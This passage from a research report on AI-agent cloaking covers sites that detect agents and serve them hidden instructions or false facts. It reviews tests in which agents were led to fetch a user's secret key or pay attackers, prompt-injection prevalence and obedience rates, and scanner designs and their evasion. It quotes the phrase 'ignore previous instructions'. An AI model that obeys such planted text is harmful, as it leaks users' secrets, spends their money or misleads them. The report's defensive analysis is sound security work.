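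An attacker can tolerate more mistakes than a site that blocks agents, so cloaking can work with a classifier that would be useless for blocking. If the classifier misses an agent, the attacker only loses an opportunity. A person who gets the agents' page by mistake may notice nothing if the instruction is in invisible text. The serious mistake is sending that page to a security researcher. An attacker can avoid most of this risk by targeting only the agents that are easiest to recognise and sending everyone else the harmless page, as Zychlinski's design does.

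### Choosing the page on the server or in the browser

The site can choose what to send at several points, and the point at which it chooses affects what an investigator can find later. For example, the hotel's page uses two more harmless marker words, JUNIPER and LAUREL. One script adds JUNIPER if `navigator.webdriver` is true. Another sends the browser's traits to the hotel's server, which returns LAUREL if they look like an agent's.

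ELDER needs no script, so it is the only one of the three methods that can reach a static fetcher. When the request arrives, the server already has the visitor's IP address, TLS handshake and headers, and it uses them to choose a page before sending any content. An investigator with an ordinary browser receives a complete, normal page with no sign that another version exists. Evidence of the other version is in the server's code and in whatever the agent saved.

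With JUNIPER, every visitor, including the investigator, receives the same script. The script contains the test and, unless it requests the word from elsewhere, some form of the word. The investigator can read the code or load the page in an automated browser and watch the word appear. Finding the test alone is weak evidence that a site is dishonest, because honest sites use similar checks against fraud.

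LAUREL combines the two. The investigator can see that the page collects browser traits and sends them away, but many analytics and anti-fraud services do this too. The server sends the word only to visitors who qualify.

| Marker word | Where the site chooses | Signals it can use | What an investigator with an ordinary browser finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELDER | on the server, before the reply | address, encrypted connection, headers, signature | nothing unusual |
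| JUNIPER | in the browser | browser traits, extensions, behaviour | the test, and usually the word in some form |
| LAUREL | on the server, after a script reports back | all of these | the script that collects the traits, but not the word |

A site needs time to recognise an agent from its behaviour. In Wang's tests, the score for behaviour and browser traits together stopped improving after about a minute, and the score for behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes. Kang's classifier scored above 0.6 after only three requests, relying mostly on network traits at first. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site could protect its content by showing a harmless page first and choosing the next page once it has identified the visitor. An attacker could do the same, so a harmless first page is little evidence that the next one is safe.

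Some AI services reuse the pages they fetch, so a cloaked page can also reach customers other than the one it was fetched for. A web archive, however, may never receive it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl, the source of most of their data, would not capture instructions that a site sends only to particular AI agents.

### Tests of cloaked pages

Zychlinski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, built a small internal website that showed people documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a different page, which said that the visitor had to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's computer and explained how to retrieve it. Zychlinski visited the site with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

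He doesn't report how many times he tried each model, which traits the server used to classify visitors, or how often it misclassified one. He also never showed the agents the same request on an uncloaked page, so the test can't show whether cloaking made them more likely to comply. There's little reason to expect that it would, because an agent can't tell that other visitors received a different page. The test does show that a site can hide such a request from people and that the three models could act on it. Those models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones might refuse more often.

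Cloaking gives an attacker more freedom in writing the page. On a page that people also visit, the attacker has to hide an instruction in tiny letters, off the screen or behind a panel, but a page that only agents receive can show it in large type as the main content. A filter that removes invisible text would therefore not have removed Zychlinski's authentication request.

According to JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*, scanning the content that people receive can't reveal the attack. This is true of a scanner that visits the site separately and looks like a person. But cloaking doesn't hide the text from a filter inside the agent's own software, which receives exactly the page that the model is about to read.

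#### False facts without commands

The security company SPLX tried a simpler version in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). Its server checked the user-agent string and sent AI visitors a different page. Those pages contained false information but no instructions.

The first site belonged to an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI tools received a profile that accused her of sabotaging products and breaking ethical rules. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations as fact.

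For the second test, SPLX wrote a job advertisement and five fictional CVs. Four were the same for every visitor, but the fifth, for a candidate named Natalie Carter, listed grander job titles and more leadership experience when an AI system requested it. Atlas gave her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model downloaded copies of the CVs that people saw, she got 26 and came last.

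Unlike Zychlinski, SPLX had a comparison, and the other four candidates scored the same in both conditions (78, 38, 34 and 27). The altered CV therefore probably caused the difference, even though the second set came from local files instead of the web. However, SPLX doesn't mention repeating either ranking, and it sells protection against such attacks.

It's also unclear how a rule based on user-agent strings detected Atlas, whose agent runs in a Chromium browser on the user's computer. SPLX says Atlas read the CVs in its "retrieval mode". Perhaps OpenAI's servers fetched the pages with the user-agent ChatGPT-User. If so, the result would not apply to pages that Atlas opens in its own window.

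The model compared the five CVs as the user asked, and its ranking was sound for the text it received. The damage came from an ordinary factual claim that only the agent could see, not from prompt injection. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore have found none, and training a model to ignore commands in web pages wouldn't help either.

#### DeepMind's account

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind preprint on SSRN by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies the ways web content can manipulate agents. In one of these, which it calls "dynamic cloaking", the site first detects behaviour typical of an agent. A script or database request then adds the trap while the page loads, so the trap is missing from the initial HTML.

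That fits JUNIPER and LAUREL better than ELDER, which is in the initial HTML of the agents' version. It also doesn't quite fit the evidence they give, since the only work they cite for dynamic cloaking against agents is Zychlinski's, in which the server chose between two complete pages. Their paper helps place cloaking among other attacks, but it adds no independent evidence that the attack works or that anyone has used it.

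### Honest reasons to treat agents differently

A site can have a legitimate reason to send agents a different page. A documentation site, for example, might offer them a Markdown version, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. It leaves out menus and styling, so the agent has less to process. This is harmless as long as both versions give the same facts. But if someone forgets to update one version and the facts no longer match, the effect on the user can resemble that of SPLX's CV test.

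Other site owners want to keep AI systems away from their content. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* describes WebCloak, a defence that scrambles a page's structure in changing ways and adds misleading text to confuse AI scrapers. According to Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends visitors it has identified as bots to AI-generated decoy pages meant to waste their time and computing power.

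Defenders can go further and deceive hostile agents. Language models can attack websites with little human help, and "Cloak, Honey, Trap", a 2025 framework by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, is meant to protect systems from such attacks. Zychlinski describes the framework as aimed against the agent, whereas he wants to use similar decoys to protect agents from malicious sites.

These defences use much the same techniques as the attacks, so finding two versions of a page is a reason to read both carefully but only weak evidence of wrongdoing. The content of the agents' version determines whether it is an attack. A shorter price list with the same prices is harmless, a maze of invented articles wastes a scraper's time, and a request for the user's secret key is an attack whoever receives it.

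A site can mislead users even when its motive is harmless. Suppose a hotel sends decoy prices to anything that looks like a scraper. A customer's booking agent could look like a scraper to the hotel's server, and would then give the customer the wrong prices. Many sites will want to admit some agents and exclude others, as Fayolle and colleagues point out with the example of an agent that books a train ticket. To do that, a site has to identify which agent is visiting, not just detect that the visitor is a machine.

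### Disguise or identification

Zychlinski proposes that agents randomise their fingerprints, varying their user-agent strings, screen sizes and other browser traits to blend in with human visitors. An attacker who can't recognise agents has to either show the instruction to everyone, including people who might report it, or give up on cloaking.

This would have worked against SPLX's server, which checked only the user-agent string, but it would work less well against a site that compares several traits, because random values can contradict each other. Fayolle and colleagues tested the "stealth" modes that some agents already have and found that they often made the agents easier to detect. In stealth mode, the crawling tool Crawl4AI reported an older browser version than its real one, which scripts could still read. It also reported a non-standard permission setting. The ordinary versions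 of Crawl4AI and Browser-Use passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, but the stealth versions failed. Browser-Use's stealth mode also connected from data centres with a poor reputation, so its browser settings may not have caused the failure.

Two clumsy disguises don't settle whether an agent can avoid recognition, and better ones are surely possible. A convincing disguise has to cover the encrypted connection, the headers, the browser and the agent's behaviour at once. For example, randomising the screen size doesn't hide a pointer that jumps straight to every button. Kang and colleagues think that changing the encrypted connection would take the most effort, though they didn't test this.

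Disguise also causes problems for honest sites, which are presumably the great majority. A site can't admit a booking agent and exclude a scraper if both are disguised as people. It also can't charge the agent's operator for access, or complain to the operator when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues list billing and access control among the reasons publishers need to recognise agents. Signed requests make both easier and prevent a scraper from using a trusted agent's name.

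The objection to identification is that hostile sites can read the signature too. Franklin and colleagues warn that if agents had to disclose their identity, attackers could use the disclosure to send them tailored malicious content. A signature would help an attacker more than any fingerprint, because it identifies the operator and is almost never wrong. The site learns who is asking, but the agent still can't tell whether people receive the same page.

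Whether an agent should identify itself by signing its requests depends mostly on how well it can hide. Signing gives away little to a careful attacker who would recognise the agent anyway, but more to careless attackers who might not have noticed it. Current evidence suggests that common agents are fairly easy to recognise, at least in laboratory conditions, so identification seems the better default for agents that shop, book and log in for people. The choice is less clear for agents that only read public pages, because they benefit less from being known.

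An operator could have the agent sign its own visits while a second, unannounced visitor requests the same page for comparison. The second visitor would still have to pass as an ordinary user, but this would be much easier than for the agent because it only has to load the page. If the server chooses which page to send at the first request, the visitor never has to imitate a person's typing or mouse movements.

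## How common these instructions are, and how often models obey them

Nobody has counted the web pages that reveal instructions for AI systems only after a script runs, the visitor clicks, or the site detects an AI agent. The large counts published so far come from searches of saved server replies, so they are better evidence about ordinary planted text, such as BIRCH on the hotel's page, than about these conditional instructions.

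### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier studies and reports, and used synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. The search returned 27,860 matches. Manual review identified 12,075 of them as planted instructions, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The rest, more than half of the matches, were other text, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

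Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, supplied another 3,312 instructions, bringing the total to 15,387. These cases can't be used to estimate how common the instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched one of their phrases. Censys found planted instructions on 1,700 hosts, compared with 285 in Common Crawl, which shows that an archive built by following links misses many sites.

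Few of the instructions were meant to steal anything. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk such as random numbers. Another group of 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse the site's content, 3,096 were meant to make bots reveal themselves, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. One instruction could count towards several groups. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer of them than the page count suggests.

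Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to replace the AI system's task outright, and conclude that defenders should look for such overrides first. But the figure is so high largely because they searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Their search would probably have missed a politely worded request to mention a certain hotel.

### The instructions that had disappeared

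In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, the researchers reloaded the pages in headless Chrome, with a 30-second wait, to check which instructions a person could see. They checked only the 4,608 instructions in ordinary HTML elements, since browsers never display headers or comments.

| Result of the reload | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present but hidden from view | 2,703 | 58.7% |
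| Visible | 236 | 5.1% |
| No longer found | 1,583 | 34.4% |
| Page could not be loaded | 86 | 1.9% |

The 1,583 missing instructions are the closest this study comes to measuring conditional content, but they could be missing for several reasons. The simplest is that the page had changed, such as when a job advertisement expired. A site might also have recognised the headless browser and sent it a different page. To check for this, the researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser with a visible window and inspected them by hand. They still list all 1,583 as removed and don't report the results of the check separately.

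Loading the page in an ordinary browser can't rule out two other explanations. A script may delete the instruction while the page loads in either browser, as with COMPASS on the ferry company's page. Or the site may send the instruction only to crawlers, perhaps to deter AI scrapers, and neither of the researchers' browsers looked like Common Crawl's crawler.

Ordinary turnover could still account for most of the missing text. Using copies from the Internet Archive, Khodayari and colleagues found that 8,600 of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages already contained a planted instruction three months before the crawl, so at most 1,076 pages gained one in that time. If pages lose instructions about as fast as they gain them, a similar number would have lost theirs by January. The missing instructions came from 1,243 pages, so turnover would have to be concentrated in HTML elements to explain nearly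 all of them. That's plausible, because job advertisements expire, while operators may never revisit a header they have set.

### What a search of saved replies misses

Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three formats: full HTTP responses, metadata, and plain text extracted from the HTML. None contains the DOM after scripts have run. Siteline's *Common Crawl*, an entry in a commercial directory of AI crawlers, also states that the crawler doesn't execute JavaScript, which fits Vercel's logs from late 2024.

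A phrase search of such an archive therefore misses text that is encoded or written by a script (such as LANTERN), text that the server sends only after a click (such as HAZEL), and anything a site withholds from the crawler.

An attacker could easily withhold text from Common Crawl's crawler. The crawler identifies itself as CCBot/2.0, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Common Crawl publishes its network addresses so that site owners can tell it from impostors. An attacker can use the same list to send the crawler a page without the hidden instructions.

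The breakdown of the 15,387 instructions is consistent with these gaps. Khodayari and colleagues sort them all by location: HTTP headers (7,887), HTML elements (4,608), structured data (1,996), comments (675) and page metadata (221). No category covers text inside running script code. Scripts might copy some of the structured data into the page, but otherwise the collection contains no script-written text. The method would produce this result whether such text is rare or common, so it isn't evidence that attackers avoid scripts. The researchers call their count a lower bound.

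### Unit 42's shares and Google's trend

Unit 42's report divides the prompts in its telemetry (data that a security company collects through its own products and scans) by delivery method. One category, which Unit 42 calls dynamic execution, covers script-written prompts.

| Delivery method | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Visible text | 37.8% |
| HTML attributes | 19.8% |
| CSS that stops the text from being displayed | 16.9% |
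| Zero-size text or containers | 6.5% |
| Text in the background colour | 4.9% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 3.5% |
| All other methods | 10.6% |

Unit 42 does not give a separate share for dynamic execution. It could account for at most 10.6%, the share of a group that presumably also includes transparent text and instructions hidden in web addresses. If Unit 42 listed the most common methods separately, dynamic execution accounts for less than 3.5%. Even that share could include doubtful cases, such as the llm7 price list.

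Unit 42 doesn't report how many prompts or pages its percentages describe, or how it selected the pages. The percentages therefore show that its systems detected script-written prompts less often than visible ones, but they are weak evidence about the web as a whole. Such figures depend heavily on selection. In Khodayari's collection, only 236 of the 15,387 instructions, or 1.5%, were confirmed as visible on the page, compared with 37.8% in Unit 42's data. Half of Khodayari's instructions were in HTTP headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list among its delivery methods.

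Google searched several Common Crawl releases for a trend in instructions aimed at AI systems. Its researchers matched well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests for AI summarisers to add context, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. A search of the first page finds the lure but not the second page's content. Instructions to steal data or delete files were less sophisticated than those in published research, and many looked like experiments or jokes.

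Google reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A single operator could cause a rise of that size by adding the same line to every page of a large site. The archive releases also differ in which pages they contain, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for that. The rise is still some evidence that more people are trying this, but it can't show whether conditional content is becoming more common, because Google searched the same kind of archive with the same kind of phrases.

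### How often models obey ordinary planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these instructions. They took 100 different instructions from their collection, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms (plain text, HTML, the raw response including headers, and a Playwright snapshot), for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of writing the summary.

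| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Trial failed | Followed, leaving out failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column is recalculated from the other two. Most failures happened because the page was too long for the model. Counting failures as cases where the model didn't follow the instruction makes the original rates for HTML and raw responses slightly too low. Leaving them out barely narrows the gap with plain text. But the small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, failed most often and also followed instructions most often, at 8.0% in plain text. They might have followed more in HTML if they had been able to read all of it.

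The rates combine two separate chances:

*P*(instruction works) = *P*(text reaches the model) × *P*(model obeys, if the text reaches it).

An instruction in an HTTP header can reach the model only in the raw response, because the other three forms omit headers. Plain text and snapshots also omit some of the hidden text in the page. The model therefore probably received no instruction in some of the plain-text trials. If that happened in half of the plain-text trials, models obeyed 7.8% of the instructions they received, not 3.9%.

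Khodayari and colleagues attribute the differences to markup, which lets the model see that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other. The results support this explanation, because models obeyed less often when given HTML or raw responses than when given plain text, even though those two forms contain the most planted text. The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that one sentence has less influence in a much longer input. For snapshots, the low rate may just mean that some of the instructions were missing.

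Across all four forms, small models followed 4.2% of instructions, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized models 0.6%. Two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, together followed instructions in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%). They pointed out the planted instruction in a quarter of their answers. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

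These low rates are for crude instructions that site owners wrote for any visiting AI system, in a task where the worst outcome was a bad summary. *Infosecurity Magazine*'s *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test closer to a real attack. The security company Zscaler built an agent and ran it with 26 different models on two live malicious sites. One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 models made the payment.

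The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real DeBank, but no model did when it had the genuine site for comparison. The attackers had also pushed both sites up in search results. Because attackers can bring agents to the few pages that contain a planted instruction, the figure of one page in 124,000 is a poor guide to how often an agent will encounter one.

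### What developers report for their own agents

Developers test their models against much stronger attacks, and some publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. The attacks' success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | browser agent, attacker who adapts to earlier results | 100 per test environment | 8.0% of attempts; 1.4% with the improved safeguards |
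| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | agent that operates a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | the same | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | browser agent, 129 scenarios | not reported | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | general injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | the same | 15 | 2.0% |

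The Opus 4.5 figures come from an Anthropic post and are included for historical reference. They can't be compared directly with the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from that model's system card. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.5 counted each attempt separately, while the 78.6% is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. A per-attempt rate can be low even if a persistent attacker would eventually succeed in many of the test environments.

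If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, so the attempts weren't independent. Probably some situations were easy to exploit and others resisted every attack, which means that an average rate can hide a few situations where attacks reliably succeed.

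The best published browser result is for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the system card, that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, because the upper bound for *n* independent trials with no successes is about 3/*n*. The Decoder doesn't mention how many attempts each scenario allowed or whether extra safeguards were running, and both would affect how to interpret the result. The result is consistent with Anthropic's summary in the card, which lists browser use among the areas where resistance to injection improved most over Opus 4.8.

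Models from other developers did considerably worse than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers more than browsers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures showing that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic, which published the comparison, had an interest in the outcome, but the benchmark comes from an outside firm. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol did well in ANGLER's independent pop-up test.

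A determined attacker can also succeed against a particular product more often than a benchmark average suggests. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time after asking it to summarise a website. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed. In a restricted coding environment, by contrast, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. The software around the model, and what that software allows without the user's approval, can evidently matter as much as the model.

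An attacker with a web page usually gets more than one attempt, because every visit by an agent is another attempt. The attacker can also test wordings on the same model beforehand. If a success rate of 0.2% per attempt held for that page, the attack would succeed about 20 times in 10,000 visits.

### Reach and obedience for conditional text

The rate in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 counts only attacks that the model encountered, so it estimates the second factor in the equation above, the chance that the model obeys text that has reached it. For conditional text, the first factor, the chance that the text reaches the model at all, varies far more. When someone pastes a link into ChatGPT or Claude, that chance is close to zero for script-written text, whatever the text says. For a browser agent, it is close to one if the text is in an ordinary paragraph when the agent takes its snapshot.

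An instruction hidden behind a click reaches the model only when the agent clicks. In ANGLER's pop-up tests, agents received the second instruction only after clicking, so the results allow a rough estimate of how often each model obeyed once it had clicked. GPT-4o carried out the attack in about half of the cases where it clicked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked nearly as often, but completed the attacker's goal in only 18% of the cases where it did.

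Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never clicked the pop-up, but apparently carried out the attacker's goal whenever it did. It clicked only a few times, so this may be chance. If it isn't, the model resisted the attack in this test by ignoring the pop-up, which would have helped less against an instruction behind a button that the user's task required it to press.

No study found so far isolates how script or interaction gating affects obedience. Khodayari and colleagues varied the form of the page but not how the instruction got into it. The marker-word tests by Writesonic and by Chen and colleagues measured which text reaches the agent, but the marker words contained no instructions. A proper test would give one agent the same instruction in the served HTML, in script-written text and behind a click, and record each time whether the instruction was in the snapshot.

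Such a test would probably find no difference for script-written text once it had loaded, because an accessibility snapshot doesn't show whether text came from the server or a script. It might find a difference for text revealed by a click, because an agent may trust text more when it has searched for it.

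## Finding hidden instructions by comparing what different clients receive

A scanner can visit the same address as several kinds of visitor and compare what it receives. This can reveal text that appears only for some visitors, which a search of saved server replies would miss. Researchers developed the method to detect search spam and phishing, and it needs some changes before it can find instructions to AI agents.

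The comparison has four steps:

1. The scanner requests one address as four clients: a simple client that runs no scripts, a headless browser, a browser that looks like a known AI agent, and an ordinary browser on a home internet connection.
2. Each client repeats its visit, perhaps three times, to show how much the page varies anyway.
3. The scanner extracts the text from every copy in the same way, lines the copies up, and sets aside the passages that appear in all of them.
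4. A person or a classifier judges the passages that remain.

Knowing which copies contain a passage also gives a clue to how it got there. The table assumes that every client keeps hidden text and that the hotel's server recognises only the third client as an agent.

| Marker word | Simple client | Headless browser | Recognisable agent | Ordinary browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH: hidden by styling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
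| CEDAR: added by a script | no | yes | yes | yes |
| COMPASS: deleted by a script | yes | no | no | no |
| ELDER: sent only to agents | no | no | yes | no |
| JUNIPER: added if the browser reports automation | no | yes | yes | no |
| DAHLIA: added after a click | no | only if it clicks | only if it clicks | only if it clicks |

BIRCH is in every copy, so this comparison can't find it. An investigator would have to compare the full text of one copy with what a person sees on the screen.

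### Why a similarity score for the whole page fails

A simpler scanner could give each pair of copies a similarity score and flag pages with low scores. One common score, the Jaccard similarity, can use every sequence of three consecutive words. "Dogs stay for free", for example, contains "dogs stay for" and "stay for free". If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two copies, their similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two copies together:

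*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose the hotel's page has 200 words and no sequence occurs twice, so it has 198 sequences. The agents' copy has a 20-word instruction at the end, which brings its total to 218. The similarity is

198 / 218 = 0.91.

Now suppose there is no attack, but the last 40 words are an advertisement and the second visitor gets a different one. The first 160 words give 158 shared sequences, and each copy has 40 of its own:

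158 / (158 + 40 + 40) = 158 / 238 = 0.66.

The harmless change looks much larger than the attack. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the advertisement but miss the instruction, and any threshold high enough to catch the instruction would also flag the advertisement. The same instruction would be even harder to detect on a 2,000-word page, where the similarity would be 1,998/2,018, or 0.99.

Repeat visits alone don't solve this. If the advertisement changes on every visit, two ordinary copies differ by 1 − 158/238 = 0.34. An ordinary copy and a copy served to agents, with a new advertisement and the instruction, differ by 1 − 158/258 = 0.39. The second difference is only 1.15 times the first, so the increase is easy to mistake for chance.

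The scanner therefore has to examine the differing text itself and distinguish an advertisement from instructions to an AI assistant, regardless of which is longer. The comparison can also expose false information like that in SPLX's altered CV, because a CV that shows different job titles to different clients is suspicious in itself.

If the judge is a language model, an attacker can write instructions for it too. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), in March 2026 the company found scripts containing text meant to manipulate its detection systems.

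### Search spam and the first large comparison

Sellers of counterfeit goods used cloaking to get their stores into Google's search results. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues analysed ten cloaking programs from underground forums to learn what a scanner would have to imitate. The programs cost between $167 and $13,188. One came with a list of more than 50 million network addresses to turn away, including those of 30 security companies.

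The researchers then built a system that visited each page three times as each of 11 clients. These clients combined desktop Chrome, Chrome for Android and a simple client with connections through Google, a cloud provider, mobile networks and homes. The system compared the copies' text, structure, images, network requests, screenshots and topics. It also divided the differences between clients by the variation between one client's own visits, and a classifier learned which combinations of differences indicated cloaking.

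The classifier correctly labelled 95.5% of 94,946 test pages. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the uncloaked pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. Overall accuracy was high despite these misses partly because 79% of the pages were uncloaked, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 79%.

Most of the false alarms the researchers examined came from failed connections, pages that changed between visits, or bot checks that Cloudflare showed to only some clients. Many of the missed stores produced errors at random, so one client's visits differed from each other as much as they differed from other clients' visits. Others had gone offline. Some labels were also wrong, so the true error rates were probably somewhat lower.

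A scanner for agent cloaking would have very few confirmed examples to learn from. When Invernizzi and colleagues had their system group pages without using labels, it did much worse, with 9.7% false alarms and 38.9% of cloaked pages missed. Those error rates may be a better guide to how a first scanner for agents would perform than the results with labels.

Invernizzi and colleagues estimate in their slides that varying what the request reveals (the network address, referring page and user-agent string) would have exposed only about a fifth of the cloaking in search results and a quarter in advertisements. Of the cloaked advertisements, about half checked whether the visitor could run scripts, and 18% waited for a click.

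### Making a script take both branches

A scanner usually has to look like the intended visitor before a cloaked page shows it the hidden content. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement when scripts in the browser decide what to show. It uses *forced execution*, which runs each branch of a script whether or not its condition is true. It also runs code that would normally wait for a click or a mouse movement.

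In any browser, forced execution runs the branch that adds JUNIPER, so the scanner gets the word without looking like an agent. It also runs the step that decodes a word like LANTERN, however well the attacker has scrambled the word.

CrawlPhish took a screenshot after each path through the code, 46 per site on average. If any of them looked clearly different from the page in an unmodified browser, it counted the site as cloaked. Between 2018 and 2019, it found such cloaking on 35,067 of 112,005 known phishing sites (31.3%). Zhang and colleagues sorted the techniques into eight types:

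| Group | Types | Share of cloaked sites |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | pop-ups, mouse detection, clicking through | 57.6% |
| Fingerprinting | cookies, referring page, user-agent string | 23.2% |
| Bot behaviour | timing, random display | 24.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some sites used several techniques.

To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 2,000 cloaked and 2,000 uncloaked phishing sites by hand. CrawlPhish wrongly flagged 29 of the uncloaked sites (1.45%), either because the ordinary browser hadn't finished drawing the page or because the page's layout shifted slightly. It missed 35 of the cloaked sites (1.75%), 32 of them because the scripts ran too long. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could add slow loops to evade detection.

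They also showed that existing scanners did poorly on pages that require interaction. They put 150 imitation phishing pages behind a mouse-movement check, a fake CAPTCHA or a notification request, and reported them to the main anti-phishing services. After seven days, Microsoft Edge was the only browser that had blocked any of the pages. It had blocked 21, because its filter misclassified their scrambled code as malware.

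CrawlPhish would need at least two changes to find instructions for AI agents. First, it would have to compare the text after each path, because it currently compares screenshots, and invisible text does not change a screenshot. Second, it would have to check whether the text contains instructions. CrawlPhish looks only for a large visual change, which is a reasonable sign of cloaking on a known phishing site. On an ordinary site, forced execution would also bring up error messages, menus and sign-in notices, so nearly every page would differ from its normal state. Nobody has tested CrawlPhish on this task, and its low error rates may not carry over.

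Forced execution can't reveal a word like LAUREL, because the script only reports the browser's traits and the server decides what to send. Running every branch still sends the same traits. Zhang and colleagues didn't see this combination of script and server in their data, and suggest that a later version could alter the browser's profile before the script sends it.

Once investigators find one cloaked site, they can compare its code with that of other sites to find many more, because criminals reuse ready-made kits. A fifth of the code groups that CrawlPhish identified accounted for about three quarters of the cloaked sites. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (Reaves and Kapravelos, 2025) describes a system that groups phishing pages by kit with 97% accuracy. If someone started selling a kit for cloaking against agents, investigators could search for its code in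 the same way.

### PhishParrot and tools for AI agents

When the server decides what to send, a crawler still has to pass as a client the site targets. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) uses a language model to choose how the crawler presents itself. The system first makes a simple visit and records the site's registration details, network traffic and text. It then looks up similar phishing sites from the past, along with records of visits that did and didn't reach the phishing page. The model suggests browser headers, a country and a type of network for a second visit, and a separate phishing detector examines the result.

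Nakano and colleagues tested PhishParrot on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025. They counted an address as phishing if at least five of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that combines their results, flagged it as malicious. PhishParrot chose 91 different disguises. With the best of three phishing detectors, it reached an accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 58.9% for a standard headless browser on a US cloud server. The difference is 33.8 percentage points, not a 33.8% improvement as the paper states.

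Better disguises probably explain only part of the gain. The best detector wrongly flagged 47.6% of non-phishing addresses when using the standard browser, but only 10.4% when using PhishParrot. Cloaking should make phishing sites look harmless, and there is no obvious reason it would make harmless sites look like phishing. Perhaps the standard browser received bot checks that confused the detector, but Nakano and colleagues don't discuss this.

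The error rates of the three systems aren't directly comparable, because each answered a different question.

| System | Question | False alarms | Missed | Work per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invernizzi and colleagues, 2016 | Is the page cloaked? | 0.9% | 18.0% | 33 visits |
| CrawlPhish, 2021 | Is this known phishing site cloaked in the browser? | 1.45% | 1.75% | 30 seconds on average |
| PhishParrot, 2025, average over three detectors | Is the page phishing? | 14.7% | 9.5% | 17 seconds on average |

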